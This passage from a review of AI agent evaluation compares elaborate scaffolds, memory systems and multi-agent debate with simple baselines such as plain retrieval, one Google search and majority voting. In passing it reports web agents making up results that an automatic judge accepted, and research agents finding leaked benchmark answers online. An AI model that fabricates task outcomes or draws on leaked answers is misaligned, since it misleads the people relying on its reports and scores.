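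This reverses the situation in 2024, when the simple system was also the cheap one. Developers now have to beat a strong baseline to show that an elaborate scaffold makes a strong model more accurate. A claim that the scaffold makes the model faster or cheaper looks easier to support, at least for some models. The LoLBench tie is a single result with few solved tasks, so it doesn't rule out a modest difference in accuracy.

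Scores from separate reports don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, mentions that mini-swe-agent reportedly scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's much larger Codex 69.1%. It draws no conclusion from these scores because the models, runs and set-ups differed, and it leaves open whether production scaffolds improve scores under matched conditions. Some of the code in production scaffolds serves purposes other than raising scores. Codex, for instance, runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do, which doesn't count towards the score on most benchmarks.

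### Removing and adding parts

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system while keeping the others the same. It can show whether a particular feature, such as memory, improves performance, which comparing whole scaffolds can't do.

A linear history is simple but expensive, because the model reads all earlier output again at every step. If 40 commands each print 2,000 tokens, the model reads

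2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.64 million

tokens of output in total. Many scaffolds reduce this by having a model summarise the older part of the history. *The Complexity Trap* compared such summaries with a cruder method that simply hides old tool outputs. In the example above, showing only the ten latest outputs would cut the total to 710,000 tokens.

The experiment used SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with five model configurations. Hiding old outputs halved the cost compared with the unmodified agent and solved as many tasks as summaries did, sometimes slightly more. Early tests in another scaffold, OpenHands, suggested the same. Combining the two methods was 7% cheaper than hiding alone and 11% cheaper than summaries alone. Managing the history is therefore worthwhile, but a scaffold that does it with model-written summaries should be compared with one that just hides old outputs. Hiding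 may save less money with providers that offer cache discounts, because it can make the cached text unusable.

Liu and colleagues tested a more ambitious kind of memory in DDR-Bench, their benchmark of database exploration. The databases hold hospital records, company accounts, and data from wearable devices with surveys of the wearers' well-being. The standard agent is a plain loop with one tool for querying databases and another for running Python code. It receives only a starting point, such as a patient's number, and decides what to investigate and when to stop. A model then checks the agent's findings against 2,058 facts that Liu and colleagues extracted from texts and surveys the agent couldn't see.

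In the memory test, Qwen3-Next-80B saw only the latest steps in full and kept a summary in a note it could read and update. In a separate test, the same model was allowed more reasoning before each step. The table gives the percentage of facts that its findings supported, first for notes written after each step and then for the final report.

| Database and output | Plain loop | With memory | With longer reasoning |
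|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts, notes | 45.6 | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| Company accounts, report | 31.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| Wearable devices, notes | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.8 |
| Wearable devices, report | 32.9 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Hospital records, notes | 16.8 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Hospital records, report | 20.8 | 14.3 | 20.7 |

Memory lowered four of the six scores, two of them by more than six points. It also increased the tokens used on all three databases, so a smaller budget can't explain the losses. When Liu and colleagues read the logs, they found that the agent with memory often read more data at a time and stopped exploring earlier.

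Longer reasoning had no consistent effect. On the company accounts, it cut the average number of steps from 28 to 12, which hurt the notes but helped the final report. Both tests used one model, and the memory test used one design. The results are therefore evidence against assuming that an added module helps, but much weaker evidence against memory in general.

Scores rose far more when Liu and colleagues turned each fact on the checklist into an explicit question and let the agent look for the answer. The average reached 43.2%, compared with 32.6% for the plain loop's notes and 28.3% for its reports. They did this to test how hard it is for an agent to choose its own goals, but the result also shows how much an agent can gain from information about what the grader will check.

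### Scripts written for the test

Programmers can put such information into a scaffold. WebArena contains 812 tasks on copies of real websites, including a shop, a map service, the discussion site Reddit and the code-hosting service GitLab. In mid-2024 an agent called SteP led its leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten percentage points ahead of the next entry.

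Kapoor and colleagues found that SteP relied on policies its developers had written for the specific tasks in WebArena. For example, several Reddit tasks require opening a user's profile, and SteP's policy has the model add "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This would fail if the site changed the format of its addresses. A task may call dozens of policies, so even rare failures would add up.

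The developers' own paper, *SteP* (2023), reports 33% on 804 of the tasks, compared with 15% for earlier agents. The gain was largest on Reddit, from 11% to 59%, and was between 14 and 18 points on the other four sites. The paper also tests a single flat prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, which scored 23% and is a more informative baseline than the earlier agents. Dividing the work among separate policies gained 10 points over the flat prompt, compared with 18 over the earlier agents, and used much shorter prompts.

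Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that SteP's developers had a different aim from WebArena's. They wanted policies that a model can combine to carry out fixed tasks known in advance. A company that processes the same returns form every day, for example, has good reason to write down the shortcuts. The 35.8% is misleading only as an estimate of how well SteP would do on websites its developers had never seen, where none of these policies would apply.

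The usual protection is a held-out set, test material that developers can't see while they build their systems. Kapoor and colleagues argue that it should match the generality developers claim for an agent. An agent for booking flights should face changed versions of booking sites, and an agent for the web in general should face entirely new tasks. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined, only five had a suitable held-out set or planned one. Among the eight that covered a whole domain, such as web browsing, only one did.

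The same standard applies when the script is the baseline. A critic could write a routine for every task in a benchmark, match an agent's score and wrongly conclude that the agent's abilities are worthless. Patrol, the fixed routine that solved ALFWorld, is less open to this objection because it learned where objects usually are from the training games and was tested on other games. Agentless also uses steps that would suit almost any Python project with tests. But Xia and colleagues measured the effect of their design choices, such as the number of patches, on the same 300 issues they used for the headline score, so the design may be partly fitted to those issues.

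Their result on SWE-bench Verified is partly reassuring. Agentless scored 38.8% there with GPT-4o, compared with 38.4% for AutoCodeRover-v2 and 23.2% for SWE-agent with the same model. However, the tasks come from the same collection of Python projects, so the scores are weak evidence about other languages or projects with few tests. SWE-bench limits the risk for mini-swe-agent with a rule that it repairs faults and clarifies the prompt but does not tune the set-up to raise scores.

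## Retrieval-only and full-context baselines

Agentless and mini-swe-agent are baselines for agents that change code. Two even simpler baselines apply to the many agents that mainly look for information on websites, in document collections or in records of earlier conversations. A retrieval-only system searches once, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and answers. A full-context system doesn't search, because its prompt contains all the text. With GPT-4, the two baselines were equally accurate on NovelQA's questions about novels.

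Both scores are hard to interpret without a closed-book check, in which the model answers without supplied text or search. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, using six sets of medical questions. On MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams, the agent scored 89.0% without web search and 91.3% with it. On the harder MedXpertQA, it scored 28.5% without search and 40.6% with it. A high MedQA score is therefore almost no evidence that an agent searches well. It may not reflect medical knowledge either, because the model could have seen the questions in training.

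### Web agents and a single Google search

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested how many of these tasks require an agent to navigate a website at all. Their baseline only writes a Google query, opens a link from the results and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks, which they graded by hand.

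Easy tasks explain only part of the 90%. If an agent solves everything that a Google search can solve, the floor formula gives its success rate on the remaining tasks as

(0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51)

or about 80%. Some of those successes were probably grading errors. WebVoyager's automatic judge often accepts an agent's final message even when the agent has made up the result. When Xue and colleagues compared this judge with human graders on a new set of tasks, the two agreed on only 74% of runs.

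The new set, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, a range that also makes site-specific shortcuts like SteP's less useful. The Google baseline solved 22% of a 100-task sample. It solved nearly half of the easy ones, which take a person at most five steps, but only 3% of the hard ones, which take at least 11.

Xue and colleagues then ran six web agents on all 300 tasks and had people grade every run. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, solved 30.7%. Three newer agents, Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.5 and Agent-E, solved between 28.0% and 30.0%. Xue and colleagues write that these three underperformed SeeAct, but each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is safer to call all four tied. Only Claude Computer Use 3.7, at 56.3%, and OpenAI's Operator, at 61.3%, did clearly better.

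The four weaker agents scored only six to nine points higher than one Google search. That comparison is slightly unfair to them. They started on the right website, but Xue and colleagues instructed them not to use Google, in order to measure navigation alone.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* later ran SeeAct and Browser-Use on the same benchmark, both with Claude Sonnet 4. Browser-Use solved 40.0% and SeeAct 36.7%, a gap within noise for 300 tasks, but Browser-Use cost about six times as much. The best of its 22 runs, SeeAct with GPT-5, reached 42.3%. These models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what web agents can do now. A new web agent should still be compared with a Google search and with SeeAct running on the same model.

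### One search or several

Live websites and search results change, so two teams that test a research agent a month apart give it slightly different tasks. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by giving every system the same fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes this setting as suited to controlled comparison.

Its 830 questions are meant to require more than one search. According to *T-Search* (2026), the necessary search terms don't appear in the question, so a system has to discover a person or thing that the question never names. Suppose a question asks which prize a novelist won, but identifies the novelist only by a bridge collapse in their home town. The page about the prize doesn't mention the bridge, so a search for the question's words will miss it. The system has to find the town, then the novelist, then the prize.

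Searching repeatedly can help a lot when the question and the answer share few words. *AgenticRAG* (2026) measured recall@1, the share of relevant documents that a system ranks first. A single search averaged 8.4%. An agent that could search repeatedly, open documents and look for words inside them reached 43.5% with GPT-5-mini and 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

That experiment shows that one search was not enough, but not that the model needed to choose its own steps. The full agent made 4.8 tool calls on average, compared with one for the baseline. A fairer baseline would be a script that always sends five differently worded queries and has the model rank the combined results once.

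A weak single-step baseline also makes multi-step retrieval look more valuable than it is. In *MC-Search* (2026), a benchmark of questions that combine text and images, the single-step baseline passes only the top passage to the model. No single passage can answer a question whose evidence is spread over several documents, however good the search is. Giving the baseline ten passages would be easy and would separate the effect of more text from the effect of more steps.

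A single well-built query can be a strong baseline. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), a model writes one keyword query for an index of 25.6 million Wikipedia documents before reading any of them. This single search had higher recall than agents that searched, read and searched again, at every number of retrieved documents tested. But those agents used Perplexity's commercial search engine instead of the same index, so the result does not show whether further searches of that index would have helped.

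### Searching the raw files

In most research agents, the model can reach documents only through a search engine, which returns a short list of passages for each query. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, removed the search engine. Their agents work on the raw files in a terminal, without embeddings or an index. They can open files, chain commands and use grep, which lists every line containing a given piece of text.

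On all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a search engine answered 69.0% correctly for $1,440. With terminal tools inside Claude Code, it answered 80.0% correctly for $1,016. The scaffold changed along with the search method, so terminal tools may not account for the full 11-point gain.

A smaller experiment with GPT-5.4 nano used a very simple scaffold and also kept the budgets similar. The table shows the results on 100 questions.

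| Tools | Accuracy (%) | Tool calls per question | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine using embeddings | 45 | 18 | 5.0 |
| grep and file reading only | 61 | 19 | 3.6 |
| Full command line | 73 | 35 | 10.2 |

The agent gained 16 points with only grep and file reading, while spending less. The size of that gain is uncertain, since its standard error is about seven points, but it can't be due to a larger budget. Gaining a further 12 points with the full command line cost nearly three times as much per question.

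The terminal agents gave better answers without finding more of the relevant documents. With the full command line, GPT-5.4 nano came across 28% of them on average, compared with 57% for the search-engine agent. Li and colleagues attribute the better answers to the agent's ability to search inside a useful document for exact names and dates, then use those to find the next clue.

The method gets much worse as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding irrelevant web pages, the Claude Code version's accuracy fell by 13.6 points on a sample of 100 questions, and its cost more than doubled. With 400,000 documents, its accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs reached the limit on tool calls. An agent can search a folder of project files this way, but a very large collection needs an index.

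Li and colleagues also report a 30.7-point lead on six sets of factual questions, but this is much weaker evidence because their agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, while the retrieval agents ran on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The lead therefore combines the effects of the terminal and a far stronger model.

### Answers found online

A fixed collection also protects against leaked answers. Copies of benchmark questions appear on dataset sites, exam-preparation pages and forums, where an agent with web access can find them. Wang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of exposure: the search results list a page connected with the benchmark, the agent opens a page containing the question, or the agent opens a page containing both the question and the answer. Only exposure to the answer was consistently associated with higher accuracy.

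Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing leaked answers for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 97% closed-book, with search off, and 99% with search on, so the leaked answers can have had little effect on its score.

Leaks could affect scores more on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer online for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. The agent scored 87% with search on and 72% with it off. Excluding those 507 questions lowers the 87% to about 85%, so most of the gain from searching seems genuine, unless the detector missed many leaks. The detector found 83% of the leaks in a hand-checked set.

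Wang and colleagues report the largest inflation, 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which they detected no exposure (20.8%). But the lower score has a standard error of 4.6 points, and they found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions. Those three answers could have added at most two points to the agent's overall score.

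Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But it found leaked answers to 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, which come from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same isolated collection of sources, publishing their search logs and restricting access to test questions.

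### Memory systems against the raw history

An assistant that works with someone for months builds up a history too long to reread before every reply. A memory system processes conversations or logs as they arrive, typically using a model to turn them into summaries, lists of facts, or a graph that links people, things and events. When a question comes, the system retrieves a few of these records and adds them to the prompt.

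Plain retrieval needs little preparation. It cuts the raw history into chunks, stores an embedding of each, and fetches the chunks most similar to the question. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) found that papers on memory systems often leave out this baseline and mainly compare new systems with older ones.

The study tested eleven memory systems with three models on three benchmarks. LongMemEval-s has questions about long chat histories, PersonaMem-v2 tests whether a model can infer a user's preferences, and MINT-Eval has questions that require combining or separating many similar records. The table gives the accuracy with two of the models, in percent. Its last row gives the best score among the eleven systems in each column, which favours the memory systems because the best one differs from column to column.

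| System | LongMemEval-s, Qwen3.6-27B | LongMemEval-s, GPT-5.6 Luna | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen3.6-27B | PersonaMem-v2, GPT-5.6 Luna | MINT-Eval, Qwen3.6-27B | MINT-Eval, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 9.0 | 17.6 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Full context | 68.4 | 84.0 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 28.7 | 39.7 |
| Plain retrieval, one round | 77.6 | 82.0 | 46.8 | 45.1 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Plain retrieval, two rounds | 81.4 | 90.0 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 33.1 | 34.5 |
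| Best memory system | 79.4 | 84.0 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 33.3 | 38.4 |

Testing eleven memory systems with three models on three benchmarks gives 99 comparisons. A memory system beat two rounds of plain retrieval in nine of them, never by more than 3.9 points, and beat a single round in 22. The single-round comparison is fairer, because He and colleagues set the amount of text each memory system could retrieve to roughly match one round. By either count, most of these systems did worse than searching the unprocessed history.

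He and colleagues mostly used the systems' official settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. In some cases they also tested only a tenth to a fifth of the questions, including 100 LongMemEval questions for GPT-5.6 Luna, so differences of a few points there are mostly noise.

To find the cause of the losses, the researchers gave the model exactly the right evidence, once as raw text and once as the memory system's records. If the model does worse with the records, the system lost information while building its memory. They also traced individual facts and found that Memory-R2 kept 73% of them intact and MemoryOS kept 98%. MemoryOS still scored below plain retrieval on LongMemEval, so preserving facts isn't enough. Records can also be harder to find than the original text, for instance because the system rephrased a fact or split it among several records.

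A simple fix is to search the raw history alongside the memory. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised SimpleMem from 73.6% to 82.8% on LongMemEval, slightly above plain retrieval's 81.4%. Mem-T rose from 75.0% to 80.0% and MemoryOS from 73.4% to 76.4%, but both remained below plain retrieval.

### Memory for an agent's own actions

Conversations contain a lot of repetition and small talk that a summary can safely drop. An agent's log is denser. It may contain hundreds of commands, error messages and database rows, and a question about it can depend on a single step. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has 2,496 questions about such logs from web browsing, software engineering, games and three other kinds of task.

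Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of questions correctly with the full context, 42.3% with plain embedding retrieval, and 46.1% with the best existing memory system. Zhao and colleagues' own system, AMA-Agent, scored 57.2%. It links events in a graph of causes and effects and can also run keyword searches on the log.

The abstract describes this as a gain of 11.16% over the strongest baseline, but that baseline is another memory system. A separate table gives the full-context score with the same model, and the lead over it is 5.4 points, which is still a real advantage but only about half the headline figure.

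A later test did not reproduce even this lead. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, ran AMA-Agent on three of the six kinds of log, also with Qwen3-32B, and it scored 12 to 17 points below full context on all three. Differences between the two teams' set-ups may explain the reversal. For example, Chen and colleagues used a strict judge, and they warn that lenient judges can change the ranking of methods on conversations. AMA-Agent's advantage over full context is uncertain until someone finds the cause.

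Chen and colleagues compared seven memory systems with full context and with Li and colleagues' terminal-search agent. They did not adapt the agent, so its memory is a folder of raw text that the model explores with grep and file reading. Across tasks ranging from personal chats to online shopping, the agent had the best average rank (3.67), followed by full context (4.00) and the best memory system, HippoRAG (4.17).

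These average ranks are close, but scores on individual tasks differ widely. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations, the terminal agent scored 45.0% and full context scored 61.5%. On HotpotQA, with 9,811 passages to search, the terminal agent scored 87.5% and full context scored 58.0%. Neither is a sufficient baseline alone, because each does badly on some tasks where the other does well.

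*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing conversational systems, also has full-context results for LoCoMo. With Qwen-3.6-27B, full context scored 66.8% and HippoRAG 47.8%. With Gemma-4-31B, HippoRAG scored 48.0%, and the table of memory systems gives full context as 69.05%. That number appears to be a copying error, because the paper's main table lists it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and gives Gemma 66.4%. Even with the lower figure, full context leads HippoRAG by 18 points.

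HippoRAG's low scores partly reflect how little text it retrieved. Full context gave the model the whole conversation, about 16,000 words on average, whereas each memory system returned ten records. For more than 60% of the questions, none of HippoRAG's ten records matched the passage with the evidence. Returning more records might have narrowed the gap. On the personalisation benchmark PersonaMem, memory systems scored higher than full context in three of eight comparisons. The largest gain came from HippoRAG, which raised Qwen's score from 65.4% to 74.4%.

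### What full context costs

Developers of memory systems can reply that accuracy was never their only aim. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) reports that a memory system scored 47.7% on LongMemEval and full context scored 52.2%, but full context needed about 110 times as many input tokens to produce its answers. Many buyers would accept a score 4.5 points lower in exchange for that reduction in tokens.

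The ratio leaves out the work of building the memory. Each LongMemEval question has its own history, so the system must process an entire history to answer one question. Counting that work would shrink the saving, especially if the system uses a language model for much of it instead of a cheaper embedding model.

The test also gives little support to ZenBrain's design, which has seven layers and many mechanisms based on neuroscience. Bering tested a simplified scoring component, and two competing systems, Letta and Mem0, scored within 1.2 points of it. On a sample of LoCoMo questions, plain retrieval beat both tested ZenBrain variants on all four measures of retrieval quality.

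Chen and colleagues counted the tokens used to build the memory as well as those used to answer questions. On LoCoMo, HippoRAG used 3,500 tokens to answer a question, plus 13,500 for that question's share of the preparation. The total of 17,000 is only 14% less than the 19,800 that full context used. On the agent logs of AMA-Bench, HippoRAG used about 176,000 tokens per question, more than five times the 33,000 that full context used. Preparation becomes worthwhile when many questions share one history, as they would for a personal assistant in daily use. But cache discounts, which these token counts don't reflect, also make repeated full-context questions cheaper.

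Full context works only while the whole history fits in the prompt; beyond that, the system has to select from it. Accuracy can drop well before that point. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on artificial logs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Full context was competitive on the shorter logs, but its accuracy fell considerably beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's stayed fairly steady. A newer model may handle longer texts. On the real logs, GPT-5.2 with full context scored 72.3%, well above AMA-Agent with Qwen3-32B.

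### Tasks that need several steps or a built memory

A system needs several steps when it can't know what to search for until it has read something. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in HotpotQA, where each question depends on two key entities, such as a person and a film. The terminal agent beat HippoRAG's prepared index by 11.3 points when the question named neither entity, but trailed it by 3.1 points when the question named both.

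Tasks that change something on a website, such as filling in a form, also need several steps, because a search alone can't complete them. One Google search scored only 3% on Online-Mind2Web's hard tasks, so that baseline accounts for little of an agent's score on them.

The case for a built memory is strongest when answers combine many scattered records. Chen and colleagues estimated how often this happens by counting the questions that no single passage, message or step could answer. They then compared two kinds of memory system with the terminal agent. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, with a plus sign where the memory system did better.

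| Benchmark | Questions that need several records (%) | Memory as a graph | Memory as summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 60.7 | +13.0 | +14.2 |
| HotpotQA | 17.7 | −15.4 | −13.0 |
| AMA-Bench, household games | 10.3 | −14.2 | −23.4 |
| AMA-Bench, database queries | 8.6 | −7.0 | −10.8 |

Four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and the one success depends on what it is compared with. LoCoMo's conversations fit in a prompt, and only two of the seven memory systems beat full context there. A built memory is therefore most clearly needed when the history is too long for the prompt, people ask about it often, and the answers are spread over many records. Chen and colleagues' own system, AutoMEM, suits such cases because it adds a prepared index to the terminal agent's tools. It scored 67.3% on LoCoMo, compared with 45.0% for the terminal agent alone and 61.5% for full context, though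 its full version used more tokens than full context did.

Memory can also store instructions for doing a task. In ALFWorld's household games, a small model with no memory won 46.7% of games, and none of the seven memory systems improved on that. When Chen and colleagues wrote a single sheet of rules from expert games and put it in the prompt, the model won 71.7%. The right instructions clearly helped, but the memory systems did not extract them from past games. A developer who claims that an agent learns from experience could use such a sheet as a baseline, since it costs almost nothing to run.

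## Several agents against one agent with the same budget

Developers can add agents that divide the work, criticise each other's answers or merge them. An early and optimistic paper, *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), connected more than a thousand agents and described a "collaborative scaling law", in which performance follows an S-shaped curve as the number of agents grows.

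If five agents each answer a question three times, the system makes 15 model calls, so comparing it with a single call can't show whether a gain came from the agents' messages or from the extra computation. Sampling one agent 15 times uses the same number of calls without any messages, so comparing the system with that baseline can separate the two effects.

### Three ways to organise the agents

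- In a debate, each agent first answers alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and writes a new one, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The system usually submits the commonest final answer.
- In a mixture-of-agents, several models (the proposers) answer the question. Each model in the next layer reads all of these answers and writes a combined one. After the last such layer, a single model, the aggregator, writes the final answer.
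- In a coordinator design, one agent splits the task into parts, gives them to other agents and assembles their results.

In many experiments, the agents are copies of one model that receive the same question. No agent has information that the others lack, and their answers differ only by chance.

### What debate adds to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model debate questions from seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to common sense, and then repeated the experiment with a second model. The copies answer independently before they debate, so a majority vote over those first five answers is a convenient baseline that always uses less compute than the full debate.

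Over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single run averaged 67.0%, the five-sample vote 74.7% and the debate 71.5%. The debate's apparent gain splits into a sampling part and a coordination part:

debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

4.5 = 7.6 + (−3.1)

with each difference calculated before rounding. A paper that reported only the single run and the debate would announce a gain of 4.5 points from discussion. In fact, sampling contributed 7.6 points and the discussion lost 3.1 of them.

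Nearly all of that loss comes from the four pairs that test arithmetic or school maths, where the vote led by 5 to 23 points. On the other ten pairs, the debate and the vote were level on average. This is good evidence that discussion didn't help these two models, but weaker evidence that it generally does harm. Qwen2.5-7B's average also fell with more discussion, from 73.8% after two rounds of revision to 70.5% after five.

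Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. Suppose each agent gives the right answer a probability of 60% and revises this belief by counting the answers it hears. On average, 60% of those answers are right, so its expected belief stays at 60%, even though some agents move towards the truth and others away from it. Voting can help even when no agent improves, but it needs the agents' errors to be independent, and agents that copy each other share more errors.

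The argument assumes that agents count answers without judging them. An agent that could tell sound reasoning from bad would tend to move towards the correct answer. Choi and colleagues improved their debates by giving correct answers more influence.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi allows for such judgement in a simple model. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right, the expected change in that share is

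(1 − p)a − pb

which is positive only while p is below a / (a + b). With a = 20% and b = 10%, the threshold is 67%. One round then raises a group that starts at 50% by 5 points and lowers a group that starts at 80% by 4. This could explain why debate sometimes helps weak models and hurts strong ones, although real agents are probably also influenced by how many others disagree with them, which the model ignores.

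### How many samples a debate costs

The five-sample vote used a much smaller budget than the debate it beat. To find how many samples would use the same budget as the debate, let K be the number of agents and T the number of rounds, counting the opening answers as the first round. One sample uses c tokens for the prompt and ℓ tokens for the answer.

Every agent reads the prompt and writes an answer in every round, which costs KT(c + ℓ) tokens in total. In each round after the first, every agent also reads the K − 1 latest answers of the others, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ. Dividing the sum by the cost of one sample gives

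KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ) is the answer's share of a sample's tokens.

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate uses the same budget as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples, so a fair baseline is a vote over 20 samples rather than a single call. Five rounds use the budget of 65 samples, or 150 if every agent rereads all the answers from all earlier rounds.

Choi and colleagues count only the rounds of revision, so each agent in their two-round debate answers three times. With r = 0.5, that debate would need the same budget as 35 samples, seven times the budget of the vote that beat it.

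The formula counts all tokens equally, but most of the tokens a debate adds are input tokens, which usually cost less than output tokens. At GPT-5's September 2025 prices, the debate that uses as many tokens as 20 samples would cost about as much as 12. Measured token counts are also better than an assumed r. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five agents debating for three rounds used as many tokens as about 22 samples, well below the 35 that the formula gives with r = 0.5.

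### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE*, from November 2026, applies this accounting to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. It describes each system's budget with a list of six resources:

- thinking tokens, which the model writes as intermediate reasoning
- total tokens
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent samples
- calls to outside tools or verifiers

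*PACE* never adds resources such as tokens and time together, because one system can use fewer tokens and still take longer. Researchers must declare which resources they will match before they look at the results. A comparison can then support a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of those resources as the system being tested, and can rule one out only if the baseline used no more. By this standard, 356 configurations were not ahead of their baseline, 51 were ahead and 109 remained undetermined.

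Multi-agent systems beat a single call in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these leads disappeared when the baseline used repeated samples. Most of those 53 leads had been small, and only 15 had been clearly larger than noise, so many were doubtful even before considering the budget. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points below sampled or budget-matched baselines.

That average covers only these nine studies and isn't an estimate for the whole field. The audit has a single author, who chose the first five studies without a search protocol. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and six of the nine were sceptical audits. Papers that introduce new systems tend to report better results. One method was 8.9 points ahead of its baselines in its developers' own results but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

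Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Debate scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference is within noise, as the 95% interval runs from debate trailing by 6.5 points to leading by 3.5. But the five debaters unanimously gave a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples, so treating agreement between agents as a sign of reliability would often mislead someone using debate.

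### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead matched thinking tokens. They set the same cap for one agent and for five multi-agent designs, then asked questions that require combining several facts. A single agent could use all the tokens in one line of reasoning, while the agents in a group had to share them. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four models on two benchmarks. In the "sequence" design, workers solve the steps of a plan one after another. In the "ensemble", a judge model picks one of several independent answers.

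| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequence | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Most of the multi-agent designs beat the single agent at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Their extra calls may have helped because the text of an answer doesn't count towards the cap. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led by at least three points. At 10,000 it was roughly level with three of the five designs, so the paper's title slightly overstates its results.

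Systems often stayed below the cap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, the sequence produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. It still did worse on the harder benchmark, MuSiQue, where the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequence missed, and the sequence correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. Tran and Kiela found that the sequence's reasoning covered more people, places and things but drifted away from the question more often.

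Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. With this model, debate scored 3 to 5 points higher on MuSiQue than the plain single agent at every token cap from 500 up. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering reduced that lead to 3 points or less.

Tran and Kiela also give an argument from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. The data processing inequality states that

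I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary of a witness statement can't contain more evidence about a crime than the statement itself. An ideal reader of C would therefore make no more mistakes than an ideal reader of M.

Unlike ideal readers, language models overlook things in long texts, so a summary can help them even though it contains less information. The inequality also assumes that one agent has all of C, so it doesn't apply when different agents hold different evidence. It also doesn't establish whether debate is better than voting. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, exchanging messages is one way to use computation on a question, and only an experiment can show whether it works better than drawing more samples.

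To test what happens when a model can't use its context well, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B and compared one agent with the sequence of agents. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead, but at 70% the sequence was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The sequence seems to help more with corrupted text than with text that is only longer.

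### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

Questions like these involve no tools and little outside feedback. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks where agents have to act. In the "independent" design, agents work without contact and the system joins their results. The "centralised" design has a coordinator, the "decentralised" one lets agents talk to each other, and the "hybrid" one combines the two. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent for the worst and best of the four designs.

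| Benchmark | Worst design (%) | Best design (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 | +81 |
| Web browsing | −35 | +9 |
| Office tasks | −11 | +6 |
| Command-line tasks | −19 | +2 |
| Fixing software bugs | −15 | −2 |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70 | −39 |

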